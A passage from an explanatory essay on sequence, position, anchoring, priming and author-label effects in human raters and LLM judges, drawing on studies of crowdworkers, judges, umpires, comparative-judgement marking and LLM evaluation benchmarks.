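| Learning the range | Discovers how good and bad the items get | Scores bunch together early and spread out later |
| Contrast | Compares each item with the one before | Scores drop after a good item and rise after a bad one |
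| Assimilation | Starts from the previous score and adjusts too little | High scores follow high scores, and low follow low |
| Fatigue | Gets tired and takes shortcuts | Judgements get worse late in the series, whatever came just before |
| Expecting runs to break | Feels that a "no" is due after several "yes" verdicts | Verdicts alternate too often, especially after a streak and on borderline items |

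Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such patterns in existing data. They predicted each crowdworker's answer from the worker's own previous answer and an expert's answer to the same item (or the average of many workers' answers). If workers judged each item on its merits, their previous answer should have made no difference.

In tasks with two possible answers, workers switched answers too often from one item to the next. In a task about which of two events happened first, the odds that workers with at least 60% accuracy gave a particular answer were about 43% lower if they had just given it. The odds were about 16% lower in a task about whether one sentence followed from another. This could be because workers contrasted each item with the previous one or expected runs of the same answer to end.

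Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite effect. Workers each scored 100 translations on a slider and tended to score a translation higher after a good one than after a bad one, which fits assimilation. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations, which Mathur and colleagues think could be enough to change the ranking of translation systems. Perhaps raters using a slider adjust from their previous score, while raters answering yes or no have no number to adjust from and are only inclined to break a run of identical answers.

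Among the more reliable workers, the influence of the previous translation's score on the next one fell by about two-thirds between the first third of the series and the last. Fatigue would have strengthened this influence, so the workers were probably still getting used to the scale at the start. Among workers whom the researchers had rejected for poor work, the influence was about six times as strong and did not steadily decline.

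### Hate speech and offensive language

In the tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues, each crowdworker received up to 50 tweets. In 2024, Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman, Bolei Ma, Rob Chew and Frauke Kreuter reported in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgements changed with the order of the items. They drew on social psychology for possible explanations.

Kern and colleagues' own results show how the labels moved when a question came first or second.

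| Design | Label | Share of tweets when asked first | Share when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch for one label, then the other | Hate speech | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Whole batch for one label, then the other | Offensive language | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| Both labels for each tweet in turn | Hate speech | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Both labels for each tweet in turn | Offensive language | 58.5% | 58.8% |

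Fatigue could explain the drops between whole batches, but so could familiarity with the range of tweets. Workers on their second pass had already read every tweet, and a mildly rude one may look harmless after the worst ones. Hate speech labels also dropped when workers answered both questions about each tweet before moving on and the hate speech question came second. Growing fatigue across the series can't easily explain that drop, because both question orders took about the same amount of work. Kern and colleagues also describe a bigger gap in a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, where workers found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Offensive language changed only from 33.8% to 35.4%.

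An LLM judge can also show sequence effects if it scores many items in one conversation. *AMEL* (2026) found that a run of mostly positive or mostly negative items pushed later verdicts further in the same direction when the new item already leaned that way. The bias was largest for items the model was unsure about, while items that clearly leaned the other way were less affected. It was about the same size after 5 items as after 50, whereas an effect of fatigue would build up. Starting a new conversation for each item would remove the history.

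### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Crowdworkers may have little training and little reason to care about the result, but Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied people who make consecutive decisions for a living. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak in a random series is due to end. Their slides on the research compare a typical imagined series of 21 coin flips, which has no run longer than two, to a real one that includes five heads in a row and five tails in a row.

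Their model compares cases to balls drawn from an urn and not put back. Suppose a judge expects five of every ten applicants to deserve asylum. After granting one application, the judge expects only four of the remaining nine to deserve it, or 44%. After granting two, the judge expects three of the remaining eight, or 38%. In reality, the next applicant is as likely to deserve asylum as before. The false expectation matters most when the evidence in the case is unclear.

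All three professions showed the predicted pattern.

- US asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it to the previous applicant. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in the order of filing. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fallacy reversed up to 2% of decisions.
- Experienced loan officers in India reviewed real loan applications in an experiment that randomised the order. Up to 9% of decisions were reversals among officers with moderate approval rates whose pay did not depend on accuracy. The effect was significantly smaller when accuracy earned more.
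- Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had just called one. The effect doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, and also after two identical calls in a row.

The estimated share of reversed decisions is 2 × b × a × (1 − a), where a is the overall share of "yes" decisions and b is how much lower the chance of a "yes" is after a "yes" than after a "no". For example, if a judge grants half of all applications, but 48% after a grant and 52% after a denial, then b is 0.04 and the estimated share reversed is 2 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%.

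The asylum and loan data don't support contrast, an obvious alternative explanation in which a very strong application makes the next one look worse. Once the analysis accounted for the previous decision, a very strong previous case did not make a rejection more likely. Self-imposed quotas also seem unlikely, because the previous decision still mattered after the researchers controlled for the share of recent approvals. Among umpires, the effect was at least as strong after obvious and correct calls, so a wish to even things out between the teams after a doubtful call probably doesn't explain it.

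Experience reduced the effect among judges and loan officers. More education and more time spent on the application also reduced it among loan officers. These results come from a working paper, but Chen and colleagues reached the same main conclusions in the published version, including that the effect is stronger among less experienced people. A lawyer who marks a series of AI-written memos as acceptable or unacceptable makes similar decisions, many of them borderline, so expertise alone probably won't prevent sequence effects.

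### Hidden repeats and rater drift

Raters sometimes notice these effects in themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and two of them rated 250 of the texts again four months later. One said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more objective. This is consistent with a contrast effect or an expectation that the run would end, but it is only one person's impression.

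A rater's standards can also change gradually over a long job, which researchers call rater drift. To check for it, researchers can repeat some early items later in the series, with new identification numbers and without telling the rater. If the verdicts change about equally often in both directions, the rater is inconsistent but hasn't drifted. If most changes go in the same direction, the rater's standard has probably changed.

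*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used this check on two researchers who marked 1,000 uses of a common phrase in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. Each researcher labelled two batches on different days, with 40 hidden repeats in each batch. The first gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second did so on 67. The first researcher's labels changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, while the second's changed to "annoying" twice and never away from it. This shows no clear drift, but with so few changes, only a large shift would have been noticeable.

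The repeats also couldn't reveal a change between the batches, which were rated on different days, because each repeat appeared in the same batch as its original. The second person found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with little change within either batch. That difference might be chance, since a test for a rise across the whole job gave a p-value of 0.07. Repeating some items from the first batch in the second would have tested for a change directly.

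Repeats can also help identify careless raters. In the translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed, each set of 100 translations included ten repeats and ten deliberately damaged versions. A careful rater should score the repeats about the same as the originals and the damaged versions lower.

### What random order can and can't fix

In the translation data, everyone who rated a given set saw it in the same order, so they shared a bias. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap between translations that followed a good one and those that followed a bad one from 0.18 to 0.12 standard deviations. Someone could exploit a fixed order by always placing a favored system's output after a good translation.

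Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order. An answer then follows a strong one for some raters and a weak one for others, so the order effects tend to cancel in the average. Instead of a bias shared by all raters, order adds random noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. If order typically shifts a single score by 0.5 points, the typical error from order is 0.25 points when averaging four raters and 0.1 when averaging 25.

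As with counterbalancing, however, the individual scores are no more accurate than before. This matters when only one person rates each answer, or when a developer trains a model on single ratings.

Randomizing the order also doesn't correct for raters' caution in early scores. In Wang and Pananjady's model, the best of five items has an expected score of 0.83 when it comes last, but it averages 0.71 across all five positions. The worst item averages 0.29, compared with 0.17 when it comes last. The average scores still rank the items correctly, but the gap between best and worst is about a third smaller than it would be if each were scored last.

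Raters may also all become stricter as they go. If the order is random, this affects every system about equally, so comparisons between systems remain fairly reliable, but the overall level of the ratings is less reliable. If raters call 10% of a chatbot's answers unsafe, that figure may partly reflect how many answers they had already read.

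## Which answer is shown first

When a rater compares two answers, one has to come first or sit on the left. The evidence suggests that this placement usually has a small effect on human raters and often a larger one on LLM judges.

### A one-point tilt in 37 million decisions

The largest record of such choices comes from No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools. Its judges see two scripts and pick the better piece of writing. In 37,264,475 human decisions, they chose the left script 19,003,267 times, or 51%.

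Chance can't plausibly explain the left script's advantage. If position made no difference, the left script should have won about 18,632,000 times, give or take 3,000. It won 371,000 more times than that, a difference of about 120 times the typical chance error. The true error is probably larger because the same judges make many decisions, but the result would still be clear if the error were ten times as large.

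The effect is nevertheless small. If two systems were equally good and one was always on the left, the one on the left would win 51 to 49, an odds ratio of 1.04. A study with 1,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would usually fail to detect an effect this small. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 10,000 comparisons.

An average of 51% could hide larger effects. If position mattered only in the closest tenth of pairs, the left script would have won 60% of those. Judges who favor the left may also partly cancel out judges who favor the right. The figure isolates the effect of position only if the better script was equally likely to be on either side, which No More Marking doesn't discuss.

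Raters can also favor the answer shown last. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) asked crowdworkers to pick the most correct answer to questions from a forum for people learning English, with the answers in random order. When shown two answers, workers chose the last more often than the first, but when shown eight, they preferred those near the top. The researchers couldn't explain the reversal, so no standard correction, such as taking a point off the left-hand answer, would suit every task.

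### Five answers in a fixed order

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience in an occupation to rate AI answers to tasks from that occupation. Each person rated five answers to the same task, each from a different model, on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more counted as a success, meaning that a manager would accept the work without edits.

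Researchers from MIT FutureTech wanted to know how much less often AI succeeds on longer tasks. Their slope is the change in the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of success when a task takes ten times as long. The five answers appeared in a fixed order until 4 February 2026 and in a random order after that.

| Ratings | Number | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 12,640 | −0.361 |
| Random order | 48,205 | −0.243 |
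| All ratings | 60,845 | −0.269 |
| All ratings, after adjustment for position | 60,845 | −0.263 |

A tenfold increase in task length cut the odds of success by about 30% in the first wave and 22% in the second. The fitted curves predict success rates of 69% in the first wave and 67% in the second for a 10-minute task, and 52% and 56% for a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours). The difference between the slopes is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

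To adjust the early ratings, Mertens and colleagues first estimated how ratings varied with position in each wave and how far the waves differed overall. They then shifted each fixed-order rating by the estimated gap between the waves plus a correction for its position, and recounted how many ratings reached 7. The slope for all the data barely changed, and they concluded that the fixed order had not meaningfully affected their results. They also point out that the random-order data support their main claim, that success declines only gently with task length, even more strongly.

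The adjustment is fairly crude. It applies the same correction to short and long tasks, so it can't directly remove a position effect that grows with task length. It also has uneven effects around the cut-off of 7. A correction of −0.1 lowers a 7 to 6.9, which no longer counts as a success, but a correction of +0.1 only raises a 6 to 6.1, which still doesn't count.

Order alone may not explain the gap between the waves, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people or tasks to each wave. Participants chose tasks from a list for their occupation, and the mix of occupations may have changed over the months. Such a change could matter a lot, because the slope was −0.39 for personal care and service jobs and close to zero for several other groups. A different mix of models could matter too, because larger models had a steeper slope than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of order, the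 researchers could have randomly given some people the fixed order and others a random one during the same weeks.

### How often LLM verdicts flip

No More Marking also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, on 398 comparisons of stories by ten-year-olds. When the company swapped the order of the two stories, 23% of the verdicts changed, and the model tended to favor the second story. The company had set the randomness in the model's output to zero, so position probably caused most of the changes.

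The company concluded that human judges have much less position bias. This is probably right, but 23% and 51% measure different things. Suppose that a judge sees every pair in both orders. If F is the share of pairs in which the first answer wins both times, and S is the share in which the second does, then

share of verdicts for the first answer = 1/2 + (F − S)/2

The model changed its choice on 23% of pairs when the two stories swapped places. If it had picked whichever story came second in all of those pairs, the second story would have won 61.5% of the time overall. People chose the first story 51% of the time, which means the share of pairs where they would pick whichever story came first is two points higher than the share where they would pick whichever came second. Those shares could be 2% and 0%, or 20% and 18%. Only showing people the same pairs in both orders would reveal the actual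 shares.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 LLM judges. On one benchmark, the judges picked the same winner in 57% to 82% of cases when the two answers switched places, depending on the model. Random variation can't explain most of the flips. GPT-4, for instance, gave its most common verdict 97% of the time when given the same prompt repeatedly, but kept the same winner after only 82% of swaps. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on one benchmark and favored the second answer on another.

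More recent models do better, though not all of them. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges could also declare a tie.

| Judge | First answer won in both orders | Second answer won in both orders | Verdict unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
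| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

A balanced average can hide order effects. Qwen3-32B favored the first and second positions about equally, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed when the two answers switched places.

A judge can flip, or change its pick when the two answers swap places, just by guessing. Random choice would produce flips in half of all pairs, so *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared its LLM judges with that baseline. The same baseline helps interpret a test by @LechMazur (2026), in which models compared two lightly edited versions of one story. The median model flipped in 45% of the pairs where it picked a winner, so it may have been mostly guessing. GPT-5.4 flipped in 66%, well above the rate for random choice,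 which suggests a real preference for one position.

No More Marking has since added AI judges to its assessments. According to its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time, while two people agree with each other about 85% of the time. Even with agreement this high, the order in which answers are shown could still affect judgements of the pairs closest in quality.

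### People and models on the same task

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of people and LLM judges on AI answers. The answers were in random order, and people preferred the second almost exactly half the time. All three LLM judges favored the second answer by a statistically significant margin, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. As with the No More Marking data, an even split among people could hide individual biases that cancel out.

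Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found order effects in models that were absent in people, but on a different kind of task. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions that people had answered for a 2019 study. In one experiment, the models estimated which of two people, a man and a woman, was a pilot and which was a flight attendant, after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. In some sessions, the models first answered a question about how often pilots and flight attendants do this. Answering that question first changed the models' estimates but not people's. In a preliminary experiment, whether the description mentioned the man or the woman first also affected how the models rated someone's guess about a worker's job, but not how people rated it.

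In a similar experiment about a doctor and a nurse, however, order affected people too. The effect size r, which runs from 0 when two sets of answers overlap completely to 1 when they don't overlap at all, was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude. Claude's estimates varied so little that a small shift was enough to separate the two sets. They were all 100% in one order and had a median of 95% in the other. These experiments changed the order of questions or people, not of competing answers, so they are weak evidence of whether a rater will favor the answer on the left.

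### What each remedy removes

Suppose a judge compares chatbots A and B on 100 prompts. A is clearly better on 50 and B on 30. The other 20 are near ties, and on those the judge always picks the answer on the left.

| Arrangement | A wins | B wins | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always on the left | 70 | 30 | – |
| A always on the right | 50 | 50 | – |
| Counterbalanced, with A on the left in exactly 50 pairs | about 60 | about 40 | – |
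| Randomised, with a coin toss for each pair | about 60 | about 40 | – |
| Same judge sees every pair in both orders | 50 | 30 | 20 |

As with longer series, counterbalancing and randomising cancel the position effect only on average. Chance still decides how many of the near ties have A on the left, so A's total will typically differ from 60 by about two. Neither method shows which verdicts depended on position.

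Judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts depend on the order, because those verdicts flip. This takes twice as many judgments, and a person may remember the first verdict and repeat it. An LLM judge can be run in a new conversation for each order, so the first verdict isn't visible the second time. With people, it is easier to show each order to a different rater, but then a disagreement may reflect a difference of opinion rather than the effect of order.

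Researchers also have to decide what to do with the flipped pairs. If they count them as ties and give each chatbot half a point, A scores 60%. If they discard them, A wins 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%, which makes the gap between the chatbots look larger than it is.

One answer may be better than the other even if a model's choice flips when their order is reversed. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigns option A a value of 5 and option B a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. Each option wins when it comes first, so judging both orders produces an apparent tie even though B is better. Yin and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the model's output and asking many times. In their example, B then wins 62.5% of the time across the two orders. When they tried this with three small models comparing paint colors, they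 found a preference in 8 of 12 apparent ties.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order and taking a majority vote doesn't remove order bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of video editing, Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts agreed 83–87% of the time across repeated runs, but the win rates changed dramatically when the two videos swapped places.

Removing position bias also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports tests of LLM judges that chose a score from a rubric, with the scores listed in different orders. Balancing the order brought the judges' scores detectably closer to human ratings than a fixed order did in 8 of 12 comparisons, and the other four were inconclusive. The gains came from the judges with the strongest initial bias.

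### Where position should matter most

Position should matter most in near ties, since a small bias can't change the verdict when one answer is much better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias as a judge was more noticeable when two models performed similarly and almost vanished when their performance was far apart. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern across their LLM judges. This is a concern for leaderboards such as *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which collects more votes on closely matched models because those are the hardest to rank.

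There is less human evidence on near ties. In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students ranked projects they had given the same grade. They did not significantly favor the projects they had seen first or last, although some students may have favored the first and others the last.

Elections offer indirect evidence. California randomly orders the alphabet used to list candidates in local elections, and *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) used this to study 23,000 contests. Being listed first raised a candidate's share of the vote by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect was close to zero in races for mayor and as high as 4 points for obscure offices such as superintendent of instruction. Voters who know little about the candidates may resemble raters who can't tell two answers apart, but voters can leave a contest blank and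 aren't paid to read carefully.

Long answers might also increase position effects, because a rater may have forgotten details of the first answer by the end of the second. None of these human studies varied answer length to test this. Among LLM judges, Shi and colleagues found only a very weak link between length and position bias. There is better human evidence about the number of answers. In August 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began to list answers with equal scores in random order instead of from oldest to newest. Using this change, Burghardt and colleagues estimate that a slightly higher place could make users up to 30% more likely to choose an answer, and that the effect was stronger when there were more answers to read.

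Tired raters may rely more on position, even if their standards don't drift over a long series. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, compared voters who faced the same contest after different numbers of other decisions. Those who had made more decisions were more likely to abstain or take a shortcut, such as voting for the first candidate on the list. This is evidence of fatigue in voters, but a similar test with raters of AI answers would need to vary how many pairs they had already judged and randomise which side each answer appeared on throughout.

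## Labels, anchors and primes seen before judging

A rater who sees one answer at a time can't show a position effect, but other things on the screen can still influence the rating, such as an automatic score, the author's name, or a model-written argument that the answer is good. Psychologists have strong evidence that numbers and labels like these change people's judgements, but much weaker evidence that unrelated cues do.

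### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) as one of three mental shortcuts that usually work well but lead to predictable errors. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

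The Many Labs project later tested 13 psychological effects, old and new, on 6,344 people in 36 samples (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*). To test anchoring, the researchers gave participants a number that was clearly too low or too high, then asked them to estimate a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago.

| Effect | d in the original study | d in Many Labs | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
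|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Wording about lives saved or lost | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Quotation from a liked or disliked person | – | 0.32 | 47% |
| American flag as a prime | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Money as a prime | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

Anchoring was the strongest of these effects, and the effect of the save-or-die wording that swayed the philosophers also replicated. However, people can take a number from a researcher as a hint, so some of the anchoring may have been sensible.

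*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 on a measure close to d. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random, happened to be nearby or measured something else, and when people had an incentive to resist it or help in doing so. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, also listed knowledge as something that reduces anchoring. *Anchoring in economics*, which combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had suggested.

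An LLM judge's score is likely to be a strong anchor by these standards because it isn't random, it applies to the same answer the rater is judging, and it may use the same scale.

### Dice and prison sentences

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether legal professionals resist anchors. Participants considered a demand for a particular sentence before choosing their own. In the first experiment, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants it was random, and in the third, participants threw dice to determine it. Higher demands led to longer sentences in all three experiments, and neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect.

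In a fourth experiment, arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high demand, which may explain the effect. A rater who sees a score of 9 out of 10 might likewise notice an answer's strengths more easily, and then sincerely believe that those strengths are the reason for the high rating.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues) reports effects of d = 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 for the first three experiments. These are large, but the dice experiment had only 52 participants, so its true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. The paper's meta-analysis of 29 studies gives a better estimate.

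| Comparison | Legal professionals and law students | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | d = 0.49 | d = 0.64 |
| High anchor against low anchor | d = 0.84 | d = 0.94 |

The gaps between professionals and lay people were not statistically significant. All these figures are probably too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. When Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for this, the two overall effects fell from 0.58 to 0.40 and from 0.91 to 0.62. Legal training may help a little, but a lawyer rating an AI-written memo still shouldn't see a score beforehand.

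The response scale can also affect judgments. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie's *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* reports a series of studies with over 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to give them in months rather than years.

Hiding an anchoring number from raters is simpler than trying to hire only people who resist anchors. Existing tests probably can't identify those people reliably. Röseler, Weber and colleagues found in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that such tests don't measure individuals consistently.

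### Priming

John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published the most famous priming experiment in 1996. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* describes how American students made sentences from lists of words. Some lists included words Americans associate with old age, such as "wrinkles", "gray" and "Florida", while others had neutral words such as "thirsty" and "clean". The students who had read the old-age words then walked down the corridor to the elevator more slowly than the others.

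Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, tried to repeat this with more participants and automatic timing, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they led half of the experimenters to expect slow walking after the old-age words and half to expect the opposite. Participants walked more slowly only when their experimenter expected it, presumably because the experimenters influenced them unintentionally. Someone running a rating session could do the same, so they shouldn't know which answers come from the developer's new model.

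The two primes in Many Labs had effects close to zero, even among people who did the priming tasks before any others. In one test, people guessed the time of day in four photographs and then answered political questions. For half of them, two of the photographs included an American flag, which was supposed to make them more conservative. In the other test, a faint picture of $100 bills behind the questions was supposed to increase support for the existing social system.

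Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of experiments in which a subtle cue was supposed to change attitudes or behavior. Of the 18 with at least one original author on the team, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was close to zero (d = 0.002).

Defenders of social priming reply that the effects depend on details of the setting that outsiders may fail to reproduce. But an effect that only its discoverers can produce would hardly matter in an ordinary rating project. A 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues did find an effect after correcting for publication bias, though such corrections work poorly if the original studies are badly biased.

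Semantic priming has much better support. People recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat", because the first word makes related ideas easier to retrieve. This doesn't mean it will change a rating. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) tested whether reading hostile sentences makes another person's behavior seem more hostile, which is closer to rating. Its two measures moved by only 0.08 points, in opposite directions.

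A developer therefore has little reason to worry about a flag on the wall or a news story a rater read at breakfast, and more reason to worry about information the rater sees about the answer itself.

### Who supposedly wrote it

Many Labs found that people agreed more with a quotation when it was attributed to George Washington than to Osama bin Laden. Labels such as "AI-generated" can have a similar effect.

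Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, tested how author labels affect judgments using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The 556 participants each saw five pairs of passages, in random positions, and chose the passage that better matched the named style, such as "Cockney" or "science fiction". About a third saw no author labels, a third saw correct labels and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

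| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between swapped and correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Swapping the labels multiplied the odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 1.75 among people and 4.21 among models. As with No More Marking's judges, repeated choices by the same people probably make the result look somewhat more certain than it is, but the difference among people is about six times its standard error. People slightly preferred GPT-4 to Queneau when judging blind, but not when they knew who wrote each passage.

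Part of the effect on people may come from Queneau's reputation. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so only one named a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only with models, whose bias was about as large as before. In another experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages written by the same 14 models, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

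Reputation can't be the whole explanation for people, though. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments in which 27,000 people evaluated creative writing by ChatGPT. Telling them that AI was involved lowered their evaluations of the same text by an average of 6.2%. Presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator didn't reliably remove the penalty.

Labels may sway people less when a text has to follow a clear rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% of the time when they were swapped, so that GPT-4's text was labeled as human. Among people, the share fell from 39% to 18%. Only 64 people judged this pair with labels, so the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them more forgiving.

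The models' explanations changed along with their choices. With correct labels, one model dismissed GPT-4's Cockney passage as standard English with some slang. When the same passage carried the human label, that model called it more natural than Queneau's. A rater's written reasons can therefore sound convincing even when the label has influenced the verdict. People gave no reasons in this study, but those who saw no labels took longer to decide (116 seconds, versus about 90 for those who did), which suggests labels may serve as a shortcut.

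A label is sometimes relevant. Someone may reasonably care whether a memoir describes a real life, or check a medical claim more carefully if its source often makes mistakes. But authorship has no bearing on whether a passage sounds Cockney, so here the change was an error.

### Reasons written by a model

An LLM judge often gives reasons as well as a score. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) studied how such reasons affect people's judgements of common sense. It used 100 questions from two tests, Social IQA (about social situations) and CommonsenseQA (about everyday facts), each with the correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one short argument for each answer and one against it.

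One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was a bedroom. The argument for this answer was that a bedroom is quiet and private, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs.

Crowdworkers rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. Palta and colleagues compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 they had collected for an earlier study in which raters saw no arguments. In that study, correct answers averaged 4.1 on Social IQA and about 4.4 on CommonsenseQA, while wrong answers averaged 2.3 and 2.4. The table shows how far the averages moved.

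| Arguments shown | Correct, Social IQA | Wrong, Social IQA | Correct, CommonsenseQA | Wrong, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments against an answer had the largest effect. Oddly, arguments for a correct answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

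Another possibility is that the new raters used the middle of the scale more. The ratings with and without arguments came from different people at different times, so the study doesn't show anyone changing their mind. Comparing the new ratings with each other avoids most of this problem. On Social IQA, correct answers averaged 3.84 with an argument in favor and 2.72 with an argument against, and wrong answers averaged 2.81 and 1.85. The arguments did affect the ratings, though the size of the shifts from the earlier ratings is uncertain.

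Palta and colleagues also report an anchoring effect, based on the finding that answers with higher ratings in the earlier study rose less or fell more in the new one. But the new raters didn't see the earlier ratings. The pattern isn't good evidence of anchoring, because an average that is high partly by luck tends to be lower the next time, and a rating near 5 has little room to rise.

### When a change is a mistake

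A rater may be right to change a score after reading a good reason. If a rater reads in a model's critique that a program crashes on empty input, then runs the program and sees the crash, they should lower the score.

How much an objection should count depends on how often the model objects to right and wrong answers:

new odds that the answer is wrong = old odds × (share of wrong answers it objects to / share of right answers it objects to)

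Suppose a rater puts the odds that an answer is wrong at 1 to 1. If the model objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an objection raises those odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the answer is wrong. If someone has told the model to object to everything, the odds stay at 1 to 1 when it objects, and only the content of the objection can justify changing them.

Palta and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for and against every answer, so the existence of an argument was no evidence of whether an answer was right. The content of the arguments doesn't seem to have helped raters much either. Without arguments, correct answers scored 1.8 points higher than wrong ones on Social IQA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. With arguments, the gap was between 0.9 and 1.5 points in every condition. The gap may have been smaller partly because the new raters used the scale differently, and wrong answers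 had less room to fall. Still, good evidence should usually widen the gap by making it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Whether a rater should see an LLM judge's score first also depends on the purpose of the rating. If a hospital wants the best possible verdict on one answer, the rater should use every reliable source, including an accurate LLM judge. But when a developer wants to test the LLM judge, the rater must not see its score first, however accurate the judge is, because that score would become part of the standard for testing it.

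### Sequential unmasking

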